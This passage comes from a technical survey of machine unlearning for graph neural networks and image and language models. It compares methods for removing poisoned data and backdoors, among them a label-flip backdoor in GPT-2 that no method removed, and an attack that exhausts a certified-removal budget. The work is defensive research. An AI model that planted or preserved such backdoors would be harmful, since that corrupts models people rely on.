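| What the developer removes | Grows with the node's degree | Grows with the number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Features and label | Yes | No |
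| One edge | No | Yes |
| Whole node | Yes | Yes |

The degree matters because a node's features enter many other nodes' averages. If a random walk starts from every node and takes $K$ steps, the expected number of walks that end at C equals the total weight of C's features in all the final averages. On the five-node path, this total is $10/9$ after two steps. For a hub with nine neighbours that have no other links, it is 4.6 after one step and about 3.2 after two. The total never exceeds the node's degree plus one, however many steps the walks take. More layers spread the same limited influence over more nodes, so the limit for removing features doesn't depend on $K$.

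Deleting a link also changes the averaging itself. Every layer then applies a different average to results that may already have changed in the layer before, and the proof adds up one such difference per layer. Deleting a node changes the average at each of its neighbours, in each layer, so the degree and the number of layers multiply. For logistic regression with $m$ labelled nodes, the limit for a node with $d - 1$ neighbours is

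$$\frac{\left(2\lambda + K\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \lambda\right)(2d - 1)\right)^2}{4\lambda^4(m-1)}$$

The square appears because a larger step covers more distance and the curvature changes more along the way. With two layers and $\lambda = 0.01$, the limit is 48 times as large for a node with ten neighbours as for a node with one.

The limit is much too loose to use directly. With 140 labelled nodes, as in Cora, it comes to about 450,000 for a node with one neighbour, while the budget under Chien and colleagues' default settings is 0.023. They use a computed bound like Guo and colleagues' instead. When they removed a fifth of Cora's nodes, unlearning this way was four times as fast as retraining for each request and reduced accuracy by only 0.1%.

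Their measurements confirmed that deleting high-degree nodes (hubs) uses more of the budget. They note that a company could rule out retraining only by refusing requests to delete hubs. This is a problem for a developer correcting a model, who may need to remove a corrupted hub.

### Large graphs

Certified edge unlearning (CEU), published by Wu and colleagues in 2023, handles batches of edges. However, Yi and Wei found that neither CEU nor Chien and colleagues' method saves much time on a large graph, because both avoid only retraining the weights and must still recompute the averages. On a citation network with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges, recomputing the averages after a deletion took over 6,000 seconds, while retraining the weights took under 80.

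ScaleGUN updates the averages locally. Each node passes its features to its neighbours but holds back any amount below a threshold. When the developer deletes an edge, ScaleGUN corrects the amounts held back at the edge's two ends and their neighbours, and passes on whatever now exceeds the threshold. Because some amounts are still held back, the averages are slightly wrong. This error adds a second term to the bound on the leftover gradient, and the noise has to hide both terms. ScaleGUN removed 5,000 edges from the large network in 20 seconds with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, while retraining took 1.91 hours.

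The threshold has to be very small. In a test with 100 single-edge deletions on the ogbn-arxiv network, a threshold of $10^{-7}$ led to retraining every time, and $10^{-10}$ led to none. Accuracy was 57.84% in both cases, so checking accuracy alone would not have shown that the first setting saved no retraining.

Yi and Wei also tested ScaleGUN on something close to a backdoor. They gave 100 training nodes in Cora extra features that no other node had, and labelled them all with a new class. The trained model assigned all 100 to the new class, along with about half of the whole graph. After ScaleGUN removed them, the model assigned none of the 100 and 0.08% of all nodes to that class. This is good evidence that certified removal can eliminate planted behaviour, but Yi and Wei gave ScaleGUN every planted node.

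### Why the guarantees need linear models

In a linear GNN, the averages don't depend on the weights, so deleting a node changes the inputs to the logistic regression by an amount the developer can calculate in advance. In an ordinary GCN, each layer's weights and nonlinearity change what the next layer averages, and the loss is no longer convex. Jain and colleagues add that the certified graph methods train a separate two-class model for each class, because the usual multi-class loss ties all the classes' weights together in one large Hessian.

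This restriction can reduce accuracy much more than the noise does. In Yi and Wei's experiments on a network of products, the linear model reached 56% accuracy, and a version with a small neural network after the averaging reached 74%. ScaleGUN's update also worked well on the second model, but without any guarantee. On the 1.6-billion-edge network, the gap was only about 3 points.

The restriction matters less when the task is to classify whole graphs, such as molecules. *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources* (2022) computes each graph's features with a fixed formula instead of a trained network, so removing a node from one graph doesn't change the features of the other graphs.

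### IDEA

*IDEA* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims for a certificate that covers ordinary nonlinear GNNs. The method can also remove only some of a node's features, which would suit a record with one wrong entry. The method has four steps.

1. Find the labelled nodes that are close enough to the removed items for message passing to change their loss.
2. Write an objective that contains the original loss plus an adjustable weight $\xi$ times a correction. The correction adds the affected nodes' losses on the new graph and subtracts their losses on the old one. At $\xi = 0$ this is the original training problem, and a suitable value of $\xi$ turns it into the retraining problem.
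3. Estimate how the best parameters move as $\xi$ changes, in the same way as the influence function does for the weight of a single example.
4. Bound the distance between the estimated and the retrained parameters, and add enough random noise to hide it.

Dong and colleagues report tighter bounds for IDEA than for earlier certified methods. Jain and colleagues nevertheless list IDEA as having no guarantee, and object that its error bounds, and therefore its noise, become large on the big graphs where retraining takes the most compute. Their scepticism seems justified for nonlinear GNNs, because bounding the distance between the unlearned and retrained parameters requires some assumption about the shape of the loss between them, and a nonlinear GNN's loss may not satisfy it.

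### Exhausting the budget on purpose

Certified removal saves computation only if the model rarely has to be retrained. Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can force more frequent retraining by contributing slightly altered training examples and later requesting their deletion. On four datasets, the number of requests the model could handle before retraining fell by 67% to 94%. For the classifier of 3s and 8s, it fell from 132 to about 8, and with less noise and weaker weight decay, the first malicious request triggered retraining.

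The attack hardly changed the model's accuracy, so ordinary testing would not reveal it. It worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set. Stronger weight decay or more noise makes retraining rarer but again lowers accuracy somewhat. Least-squares regression is immune because its Newton step leaves no error to accumulate.

This attack wastes computation but doesn't break the guarantee. A more serious limitation for corrupted data is that the certificate covers only the examples the developer names, so, like exact unlearning, it does nothing about corruption she hasn't found. In the ten-number example, removing three of the five corrupted values leaves a wrong fit of 3.86, which would still qualify for a certificate with $\epsilon = \delta = 0$.

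The second inequality in the definition limits how much better than retraining the result can be. If retraining without the identified poison removes a backdoor in only 10% of runs, a certified method with $\epsilon = 1$ can remove it in at most about 27% of runs. Any method that does much better with the same identified examples can't be certified at that level.

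## Approximate unlearning without a proven bound

Most unlearning methods for deep networks have no proven guarantee. They change the trained parameters by a rule meant to undo the effect of the corrupted examples, and whether this works can only be tested by experiment. The methods below start from the original model's parameters $\theta_0$ and use the identified set $S_f$, the remaining data $D_r = D \setminus S_f$, or both.

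### Fine-tuning and gradient ascent

The simplest method is to continue training on the remaining data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, write each step as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t(\theta_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient on a batch from $D_r$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This assumes that removing a few examples barely moves the minimum of the loss, so that training soon reaches the new one. It works in the ten-number example with one corrupted 11, where every step moves the fit some of the way from 2 towards 1.

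A backdoor is harder to remove by fine-tuning on clean images. Suppose the model has a weight on a feature that is 1 when a sign carries the trigger sticker and 0 otherwise. The gradient for that weight is proportional to the feature, so it is zero on clean images, and only weight decay changes the weight. With the settings Pawelczyk and colleagues used and batches of 128 images, ten passes through 50,000 training images would shrink the weight by about 2%. In a real network, the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, so fine-tuning usually weakens the backdoor slightly more than this.

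One variant, noisy fine-tuning, adds random noise to every step. Two others change only the last few layers, on the assumption that the damage is there. CFk continues training those layers, and EUk resets them to random values and retrains them.

*Gradient ascent* takes steps that increase the loss on the identified set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla \ell(S_f, \theta_t)$$

Gradient ascent assumes that a model can unlearn an example by reversing the training steps that used it. But those steps depended on the parameters at the time. The loss also has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on the corrupted value 11 moves the fit from 2 to 1.1, then to 0.11, then to $-0.98$, and each step is larger than the last.

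An older version, Amnesiac unlearning, records every parameter update during training and later reverses the updates from batches that contained the deleted examples. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested this on a small image network. The records took up 428 gigabytes, and deleting 1,000 images from one class cut test accuracy from 93% to 69%.

NegGrad+ combines the two approaches by minimising $\beta$ times the average loss on the remaining data minus $(1-\beta)$ times the average loss on the identified set. This keeps the parameters from diverging if $\beta$ is large enough, but the minimum isn't the solution that retraining would give. In the ten-number example, the minimum is at $-0.25$ for $\beta = 0.9$ and at 0.99 for $\beta = 0.999$. The second result is good mainly because the objective is then almost entirely the fine-tuning loss.

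### SCRUB and the bad teacher

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. SCRUB, introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), uses the original model as the teacher and trains the student to match it on the remaining data and differ from it on the identified set. Let $d(x)$ be the *KL divergence* between the two models' predictions for $x$, which is zero when they give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. SCRUB minimises

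$$\frac{\alpha}{|D_r|}\sum_{D_r} d(x) + \frac{\gamma}{|D_r|}\sum_{D_r} \ell(F_\theta(x), y) - \frac{1}{|S_f|}\sum_{S_f} d(x)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. The procedure is as follows.

1. Copy the original model to make the student.
2. Make one pass through the identified set, increasing $d$.
3. Make one pass through the remaining data, reducing $d$ and the ordinary loss.
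4. Alternate between these passes until the error on the identified set has risen without harming the remaining data.
5. If that error has risen too far, "rewind" to bring it back down.

The method includes a pass through the remaining data because increasing $d$ alone also damaged the model's performance on that data.

Like the PBRF, SCRUB tends to preserve mistakes learned from undiscovered corruption. The last term also contains no information about the right answer. It moves the prediction for a stop sign with a sticker away from "speed limit", and the developer has to hope that the remaining data move it to "stop".

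Chundawat and colleagues' "bad teacher" method, from 2023, uses two teachers. The student learns to match the original model on the remaining data and a network with random, untrained weights on the identified set:

$$\sum_{D_r} \text{KL}\big(F_{\theta_0}(x)\,\|\,F_\theta(x)\big) + \sum_{S_f} \text{KL}\big(F_{\text{random}}(x)\,\|\,F_\theta(x)\big)$$

The second term has a lower bound, so minimizing it can't diverge as gradient ascent does. But it trains the model to predict at random on the identified examples, which doesn't suit a developer who wants them classified correctly.

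The method may also hide what the model has learned instead of removing it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on ten clean, unpoisoned classes that a model had unlearned with a bad teacher. Accuracy on these classes was 0–18% after unlearning, and one relearning method brought it back to 70–98%. *RULER* (2026) found a different fault in a version with only the untrained teacher. The model's outputs passed the checks, but when 1% of the records were to be removed, the method pushed those records further from the retained data than four other approximate methods did.

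### Selective Synaptic Dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) introduced SSD, a method that needs no further training. It assumes that some parameters matter a lot to the data identified for removal and little to the rest of the training data, and it shrinks those parameters.

To measure how much a parameter matters to a set of examples, SSD averages the square of the loss gradient for that parameter. This is the parameter's entry on the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*, a stand-in for curvature that needs only first derivatives. If $I_{f,i}$ is the importance of parameter $\theta_i$ to the identified set and $I_{D,i}$ its importance to the full training set, then

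$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\left(\lambda\, \dfrac{I_{D,i}}{I_{f,i}},\; 1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } I_{f,i} > \alpha\, I_{D,i} \\[2mm] \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ determines which parameters shrink and $\lambda$ by how much. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a parameter that is 40 times as important to the identified set as to the full training set shrinks to a fortieth of its value, while one that is three times as important doesn't change. The full training set includes the identified examples, so if they make up a tenth of it, the ratio of the two importances can't exceed 10, and $\alpha$ must be below 10 for any parameter to shrink.

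SSD only moves parameters towards zero. This suits a weight that exists because of a trigger, but not one that corruption has made too small. In the path example, corruption leaves the weight at 2/3, whereas clean training would have set it to 1.

The assumption also fails when the identified examples resemble the rest. Li and colleagues used SSD to remove a whole class of clean images, and test accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 84.2% for retraining. When they removed 1,000 images chosen at random from all classes, accuracy fell from 93% to 50%. There were no parameters distinctive to those images, so SSD shrank ones that the whole model needed.

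### When every poisoned example is known

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested each method in the easiest case, where the developer has found all the poisoned data. They covered gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, SSD and the four kinds of fine-tuning above, but not the bad teacher.

Their image model was ResNet-18, a standard network, trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10. Their language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, trained for 10 passes through 25,000 film reviews to tell positive ones from negative. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the compute of the original training run, and they also tried 4%, 6% and 8%. Most results are averages over eight runs for images and five for text. There were four attacks:

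- **Targeted.** The attacker slightly alters 750 images, 1.5% of the training set, so that their gradients point the same way as the gradient that would teach the model to misread one chosen photograph. The labels stay correct.
- **Backdoor.** The attacker changes the labels of all 355 training reviews that contain the word "Disney".
- **Indiscriminate.** The attacker picks a bad set of parameters, then alters 750 to 1,250 images until their gradients cancel those of the clean images at that point, so that training can settle there. The changes to the pixels had no size limit, which Pawelczyk and colleagues admit may be unrealistic.
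- **Gaussian.** The attacker adds random noise to some training inputs and keeps a record of it. This does no noticeable harm, but it leaves a trace that is easy to measure.

To measure the trace, they take the clean version of each poisoned image and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to its pixels. They then compare $g$ with the noise $\xi$ that they had added:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\epsilon\, \|g\|}$$

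where $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model doesn't depend on the noise, these scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one run, the mean was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and still 0.23 away after noisy fine-tuning, so about two thirds of the shift remained.

A second measure, easier to compare across methods, is the percentage of poisoned images whose scores pass a threshold that only 1% of scores for fresh, unused noise would pass. For a model with no trace of the poison left, this would also be 1%. The table gives results for ResNet-18 after ten passes, with accuracy in percent.

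| Method | Accuracy, 750 indiscriminate poisons | Accuracy, 1,250 indiscriminate poisons | Gaussian poisons detected | Accuracy, Gaussian poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7 | 69.6 | 2.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7 | 86.7 | 2.8% | 90.2 |
| CFk | 71.2 | 63.8 | 2.7% | 90.2 |
| EUk | 49.9 | 43.3 | 2.6% | 88.8 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.5% | 87.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.4% | 85.0 |
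| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.8% | 62.1 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 | – | – |
| Retraining | 89.2 | 89.2 | 1.0% | 89.9 |

No method matched retraining, but some came much closer than the paper's title suggests. With the larger amount of indiscriminate poison, fine-tuning recovered 87% of the accuracy that retraining would have restored, and SCRUB recovered 74%. Pawelczyk and colleagues' claim that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack is inconsistent with their own results. CFk and EUk made the model worse than it was before unlearning.

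The scores of 10% match random guessing. Noisy fine-tuning's score is strange because the method differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in a little added noise. The original table's caption names only NegGrad+ and gradient ascent as having collapsed, so either the table contains an error or the settings for noisy fine-tuning were badly wrong for this attack.

The results for the other two attacks match the paper's title more closely. Fine-tuning, CFk and EUk kept the model accurate after targeted poisoning but did little or nothing to stop it misclassifying the chosen image. Gradient ascent helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. The attack itself failed on about 70% of the images tried, so those images couldn't be used to test unlearning.

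On GPT-2, none of the tested methods removed the "Disney" backdoor. EUk reduced accuracy to zero, probably because resetting the last layers destroyed the model's ability to produce text. With Gaussian poisons in 2.5% of the reviews, noisy fine-tuning reduced the detection rate from 14.3% to 11.0%, at a threshold that 10% of fresh noise would pass. However, accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

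The Gaussian results matter least to a developer correcting a model, because the trace of poison that remained changes no predictions. The targeted and backdoor results are more worrying because the poison's harmful effects remained.

### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. To test this, they trained logistic regression on features from a clean ResNet-18, using a dataset with 384 poisoned examples. Removing the poisoned examples and retraining moved the weights much further than removing 384 random clean examples did.

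This fits some of the results. Detection of Gaussian poisons fell from 2.0% after six passes of noisy fine-tuning to 1.5% after ten, so a longer run might have reduced it further. With EUk, detection stayed at about 2.6%, so more steps would probably not have helped.

Their other explanation is that the poison moves the parameters in a direction that clean data barely affect, as with the sticker weight above. They built a regression problem with 1,000 features, of which only 50 carried much information, and added 1,000 indiscriminately poisoned examples. The gradients on clean data were nearly at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison. These gradients were not nearly at right angles to the equally large change needed to remove a set of clean examples.

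They conclude that an unlearning method has to use the poisoned examples. This is plausible for backdoors, but their test used indiscriminate poisons, and fine-tuning on clean data mostly repaired the damage from those in ResNet-18. Using the poisoned examples is also not enough. Gradient ascent uses them but ruins the model, so a method must also determine how far to move the parameters, not just in which direction.

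### Different attacks, different winners

The depoisoning tests in MUBox also assume that the developer has found all the poison. Li and colleagues again used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with simpler attacks. One attack swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as 0 and 9, for 2,500 or 5,000 training images. The other put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5,000 images and relabelled them all as class 0.

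The tests with swapped labels measured accuracy on the affected classes and how often the model still gave the wrong labels it had learned. SCRUB did well on both measures with 2,500 and 5,000 mislabelled images. The bad teacher also restored accuracy, at least with 2,500. SSD removed the wrong labels but made the model less accurate, as one would expect, since a model that has learned to confuse two classes does so with the same parameters that recognise them. Some rankings changed with the number of mislabelled images. $\ell_1$-sparsity, which pushes many parameters to zero, left many of the wrong labels in place with 2,500 but gave the best balance of any method between accuracy and removing wrong labels with 5,000.

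Most methods, including SCRUB, the bad teacher and SSD, removed the backdoor. They cut the attack's success rate to around 10%, which is as low as it can go when a tenth of the test images really belong to class 0. FCS and NIU, two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, had been among the best methods against 2,500 swapped labels. But the attack still succeeded 35% of the time after FCS, and its success rate also stayed high after NIU.

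These results are much better than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, probably mostly because the attacks differ. A fixed patch with a wrong label teaches the model a simple rule that it doesn't need for clean images, which is close to the case SSD was designed for. Goel and colleagues found that SSD removed such a backdoor even when they had identified only 10% of the poison. In the targeted attack, by contrast, the 750 altered images have correct labels and share no visible pattern. Pawelczyk and colleagues give much the same reason for SSD's poor results in their tests.

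### Tuning and newer methods

Poor tuning may explain some of these methods' failures. It is a less plausible explanation for SSD, because Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a range of settings and none removed the Gaussian poisons before the model's accuracy began to fall. It is more plausible for SCRUB and NegGrad+, for which they list only one set of weights each, and for noisy fine-tuning if its collapse is real.

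Tuning takes compute, though, and ten attempts at 10% of the training budget each use as much as retraining. Some methods are much faster. In the MUBox tests, SCRUB removed 1,000 images in 3% of the retraining time, SSD in 0.8% and the bad teacher in 0.4%, so dozens of attempts would take less time than retraining.

The developer also needs a way to test whether the attack still works, so that she can choose the unlearning method's settings. If she knows the trigger, she can add it to clean images and check the model's predictions. After a targeted attack, she may not know which photograph the attacker chose, and without it she can't tell which settings work.

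Newer methods have made progress on particular attacks. Schoepf made SSD less sensitive to outliers, which cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. The modified method removed triggers with only part of the poison identified.

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) suggests that success against a patch trigger doesn't carry over to other triggers. Yu tried to remove a backdoor from ResNet-18 without changing its parameters, by deleting the trigger's direction from the network's internal features. Yu computed this direction from pairs of the same image with and without the trigger, to give the method its best chance. The method worked mainly on the patch. The attack still succeeded 68% of the time when the trigger was a slight warping of the image, 89% when it was a faint second image and 94% when it was a wave pattern.

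Yu's explanation is that deleting the direction lowers the score of the attacker's class and may raise others, but the prediction changes only if the combined shift is larger than the lead the attacker's class had. Yu's own method instead detects unusual features at prediction time and replaces them with neutral ones. This reduced the attack's average success rate over the four triggers to 7%, but it leaves the backdoor in the parameters.

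A low attack success rate can also be temporary. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, took models that leading defences had apparently repaired and trained them briefly on data with a few poisoned examples. The attack's success rate rose above 80% again in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training. The defences had apparently left most of the backdoor in the parameters. These defences used only a small clean dataset, so a developer who also has the poisoned examples might do better.

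Zhu and colleagues argue that the training meant to remove a backdoor must resemble the training that created it and interfere as little as possible with the ordinary task. Their argument is close to Pawelczyk and colleagues' second explanation. Their method therefore generates altered images that imitate the unknown trigger and trains the model to classify them correctly. They report that the backdoor stays gone even after attempts to revive it. A developer who has found the poisoned images already has real examples of the trigger, so she could try correcting their labels and training on them. That wouldn't help against a targeted attack like the one above, because the labels are already correct.

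## Approximate unlearning on graph neural networks

An unlearning method for graph neural networks has to handle the neighbours of the deleted items as well as the items themselves, and the main methods differ mostly in how they do this.

The five-node path from earlier is a useful test case when node C holds a corrupted value of 12, the other nodes hold 3, and only A and E have labels. Training on this data gives a weight of 2/3 instead of 1, so deleting C without changing the weight leaves the model predicting 2 instead of 3.

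### GIF

The influence function for independent examples assumes that removing one example leaves the model's predictions for all the others unchanged. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GIF*, drop this assumption. Let $L_0(\theta)$ be the total loss on the original graph $G$, and let $G \setminus S_f$ be the graph without the identified items. Retraining minimises $L_0(\theta) - \Delta L(\theta)$, where

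$$\Delta L(\theta) = \sum_{u \in R} \ell(F_\theta(G)_u, y_u) + \sum_{u \in N} \big[\ell(F_\theta(G)_u, y_u) - \ell(F_\theta(G \setminus S_f)_u, y_u)\big]$$

Here $R$ contains the removed nodes that have labels, and $N$ contains the remaining labelled nodes whose predictions change. For every other node, the old and new losses are equal and cancel.

At the retrained parameters $\hat\theta$, the gradient of $L_0 - \Delta L$ is zero. At the original parameters $\theta_0$, the gradient of $L_0$ is zero. Approximating the gradients by straight lines around $\theta_0$ gives

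$$H(\hat\theta - \theta_0) - \nabla \Delta L(\theta_0) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\theta \approx \theta_0 + H^{-1}\nabla \Delta L(\theta_0)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the original loss. This step ignores the curvature of $\Delta L$, on the grounds that the deleted part of the graph is small. The first sum in $\Delta L$ gives the ordinary influence estimate, and the second is GIF's extra term for neighbours. Chen, Li and colleagues had derived a similar term for a simplified GCN with a convex loss. GIF computes it from the predictions of the whole network, so it works with any type of GNN, though the derivation still assumes convexity.

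On the path, C has no label, so the ordinary influence estimate is zero and the weight stays at 2/3. GIF does better because it uses the change in A's and E's gradients. At the old weight, the model fits the labels of A and E perfectly on the old graph, so their gradients are zero. On the new graph it predicts 2 for each of them instead of 3, which gives each a gradient of $-3$. The Hessian on the old graph is $2 \times 4.5^2 = 40.5$, so GIF raises the weight by $6/40.5$, to about 0.81, which is less than half the distance from 2/3 to 1. A Newton step would use the Hessian on the new graph, $2 \times 3^2 = 18$, and reach 1 exactly.

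There can be many neighbours in $N$. In a graph neural network with $k$ layers, removing a node's features affects nodes up to $k$ hops away, and removing an edge affects nodes within $k$ hops of either end. Removing a whole node affects nodes up to $k + 1$ hops away. *Adaptive Graph Unlearning* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 1% of the nodes from two product graphs affects over 70% of the others, even when the neural network has only two layers.

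GIF avoids inverting the Hessian by iterating. With $v = \nabla \Delta L(\theta_0)$, it starts from $r = v$ and repeats

$$r \leftarrow v + r - \lambda H r$$

a hundred times, then multiplies the result by $\lambda$. If the iteration settles, $\lambda H r = v$, so $\lambda r$ is the required $H^{-1}v$. Each round needs only the product of the Hessian with a list of numbers, which a computer can calculate without ever storing the Hessian. If $\lambda$ is too large, the iteration diverges, and if it is too small, a hundred rounds are not enough.

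This sensitivity may explain why GIF's results vary so much. When Wu and colleagues deleted 5% of Cora's links, a GCN updated by GIF had an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of 82.2%, compared with 82.1% for retraining. The update took 0.16 seconds, while retraining took 6.3. In *Erase Then Rectify* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a GCN updated by GIF scored 73.7% on PubMed, compared with 89.7% for retraining. With GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, the gap was less than half a percentage point.

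Wu and colleagues also ran a test closer to correcting a model. They argue that accuracy alone can't show whether a method has removed anything, because a method could preserve accuracy by hardly changing the parameters. They added false links to Cora between papers on different topics, trained on the altered graph, and used each method to unlearn those links. As they added more false links, the GCN's score fell from 81.9% to 76.0%. The ordinary influence function raised the scores by 5% to 10%, and GIF raised them by roughly another 2% to 5%.

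This result is encouraging, although the developer in this test knew every false link. The comparison also lacks a baseline that removes the false links from the graph but keeps the weights fixed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing the weights.

### GNNDelete

GNNDelete, which Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the original weights frozen. It inserts a small trainable transformation after each layer and applies it only to nodes near the deleted edges. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Unlink to Unlearn*, describe the two losses that train these transformations:

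- The first makes the representations of the two nodes at the ends of a deleted edge resemble those of a random pair of nodes.
- The second keeps the representations of other nearby nodes as they were before the deletion.

GNNDelete weights the two losses equally by default. Tan and colleagues tested it on *link prediction*, the task of predicting which nodes are linked. After GNNDelete unlearned 5% of the edges, the model's predicted probability fell for 92.4% of the remaining edges. Retraining left most of these predictions nearly unchanged. Tan and colleagues call this drop *over-forgetting* and attribute it to the first loss. Two nodes with a real link usually have something in common, so they should still look more alike than a random pair after the developer deletes the link. Removing the first loss prevented most of the damage.

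Their criticism applies less to false links, because if an attacker links two papers on unrelated topics, their nodes should look like a random pair. The second loss is a bigger problem for a developer correcting a model. Its targets come from the original graph, which still includes the deleted edge, so it trains the neighbours to keep any distortion the edge caused. The transformations also don't apply to distant nodes. The isolated node F from earlier, whose prediction falls from 3 to 2 only because of the corrupted weight, would stay at 2.

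### Removing the links and nothing else

Tan and colleagues' own method, Unlink to Unlearn (UtU), drops both losses and all training. It deletes the unwanted edges from the input graph and applies the original weights to the remaining graph. They justify this by pointing out that edges mainly carry messages, while most of a GNN's parameters are in the step that updates each node afterwards.

Link prediction was measured by AUC, the probability that the model rates a random real link above a random false one. After 5% of the links were removed from CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, UtU with a GCN reached 0.965, compared with 0.967 for retraining and 0.922 for GNNDelete. On one collaboration network, GIF with a type of GNN called GIN scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

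Tan and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack against each model. A method does well on this test if the attack succeeds about as often as it does against a retrained model. They report an average gap of 1.58 percentage points for UtU, but positive and negative gaps cancel in that average. The average absolute gap is about 3.0 points, still the smallest of the five methods they compared. GNNDelete's is about 8.3 points.

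UtU works in these tests because deleting a few random, genuine links hardly changes what the model should have learned, as Tan and colleagues suggest. On the path, UtU would give the prediction of 2, since it cleans the input graph but leaves the corrupted weight unchanged. UtU's success in these tests also shows that testing with clean data can be misleading, because a method can score well without unlearning anything from the parameters.

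### MEGU and ETR

MEGU, introduced in *Towards Effective and General Graph Unlearning via Mutual Evolution* (2024), first identifies the neighbours that a deletion affects most. It then trains the model simultaneously to forget the deleted items and to predict the rest correctly. Because this training uses the remaining data, it should also raise the weight on the path from 2/3 towards 1. According to Yang and colleagues, the training makes MEGU computationally demanding on large graphs.

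Their own method, Erase then Rectify (ETR), edits the parameters directly. It adapts Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks parameters that matter much more to the deleted data than to the full training set. ETR adds a rule for parameters that matter to both the deleted nodes and their neighbours. Let $I_{D,i}$, $I_{f,i}$ and $I_{k,i}$ be the importance of parameter $\theta_i$ to the full training set, to the deleted nodes and to their neighbours within $k$ hops. The Erase step is

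$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \gamma\, \dfrac{I_{D,i}}{I_{f,i}}\,\theta_i & \text{if } I_{f,i} > \gamma I_{D,i} \\[3mm] \eta\, \dfrac{I_{D,i}^2}{I_{f,i} I_{k,i}}\,\theta_i & \text{otherwise, if } I_{f,i} I_{k,i} > \eta I_{D,i}^2 \\[3mm] \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 10$ and $\eta = 20$. A parameter that is 40 times as important to the deleted nodes as to the full set shrinks to a quarter of its value. One that is 8 times as important to the deleted nodes and 5 times as important to their neighbours passes the second test, because $8 \times 5 = 40$ is greater than $\eta$, and shrinks to half its value. ETR sets both thresholds automatically so that a chosen percentage of the parameters passes each test.

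The Rectify step then takes one gradient step on the remaining data. To avoid processing all of it, ETR assumes that gradients far from the deleted nodes haven't changed. It takes the total gradient stored at the end of training, subtracts the old contributions of the deleted nodes and their neighbours, and adds the neighbours' new ones. On the path, Erase does nothing, since C has no label and so no loss of its own. Rectify increases the weight from 2/3 by an amount that depends on the step size.

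Yang and colleagues report that ETR is on average 4,583.9 times faster than retraining and uses 4.2 times less memory. In their tests on Cora with a GCN, ETR took 0.02 seconds and scored 83.5%, while retraining took 7.5 seconds and scored 84.4%.

### Comparing the methods with retraining

Jain and colleagues independently tested these claims in a benchmark published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The benchmark covers seven graphs, from Cora to Reddit, a social network with 233,000 nodes and 115 million links. Unless stated otherwise, they trained a GCN, deleted 10% of the training nodes at random, ran every method at its default settings and repeated each experiment five times.

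Each table cell lists accuracy, then fidelity to the retrained model, both in percent. IDEA is the method described earlier that adds noise to an influence estimate.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | Photo | Amazon-Ratings | Roman-Empire | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 77 | 92 | 43 | 41 | 61 |
| Retrained | 88 | 73 | 93 | 43 | 41 | 60 |
| MEGU | 89 / 95 | 77 / 85 | 92 / 99 | 42 / 84 | 41 / 86 | 61 / 91 |
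| GIF | 88 / 93 | 76 / 82 | 92 / 97 | 43 / 87 | 44 / 57 | 59 / 85 |
| IDEA | 87 / 92 | 77 / 83 | 93 / 95 | 41 / 82 | 48 / 53 | 56 / 76 |
| ETR | 89 / 88 | 81 / 82 | 93 / 96 | 41 / 81 | 30 / 48 | 58 / 83 |
| GNNDelete | 76 / 79 | 76 / 83 | 34 / 35 | 37 / 67 | 33 / 62 | out of memory |

MEGU has the best fidelity overall among the methods that work on an ordinary GCN. GIF and IDEA come close on the first three graphs, where linked nodes usually share a class. On Roman-Empire, where they often don't, GIF's model is 3 points more accurate than the retrained one but predicts a different class on 43% of the nodes, which comparing accuracy alone would not show.

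GNNDelete's accuracy was only 34% on Photo. However, Yang and colleagues had found it much less damaging on their graphs. On Cora, for example, its accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 84.4% for retraining. Default settings may have been a poor choice for some graphs.

MEGU's accuracy matches the original model's to the nearest percent on five of the six graphs, so leaving the model alone would have done about as well by this measure. The fidelity scores would be more informative if compared with the original model's own fidelity, which Jain and colleagues plot only for Cora, and with the agreement between two models retrained with different random seeds.

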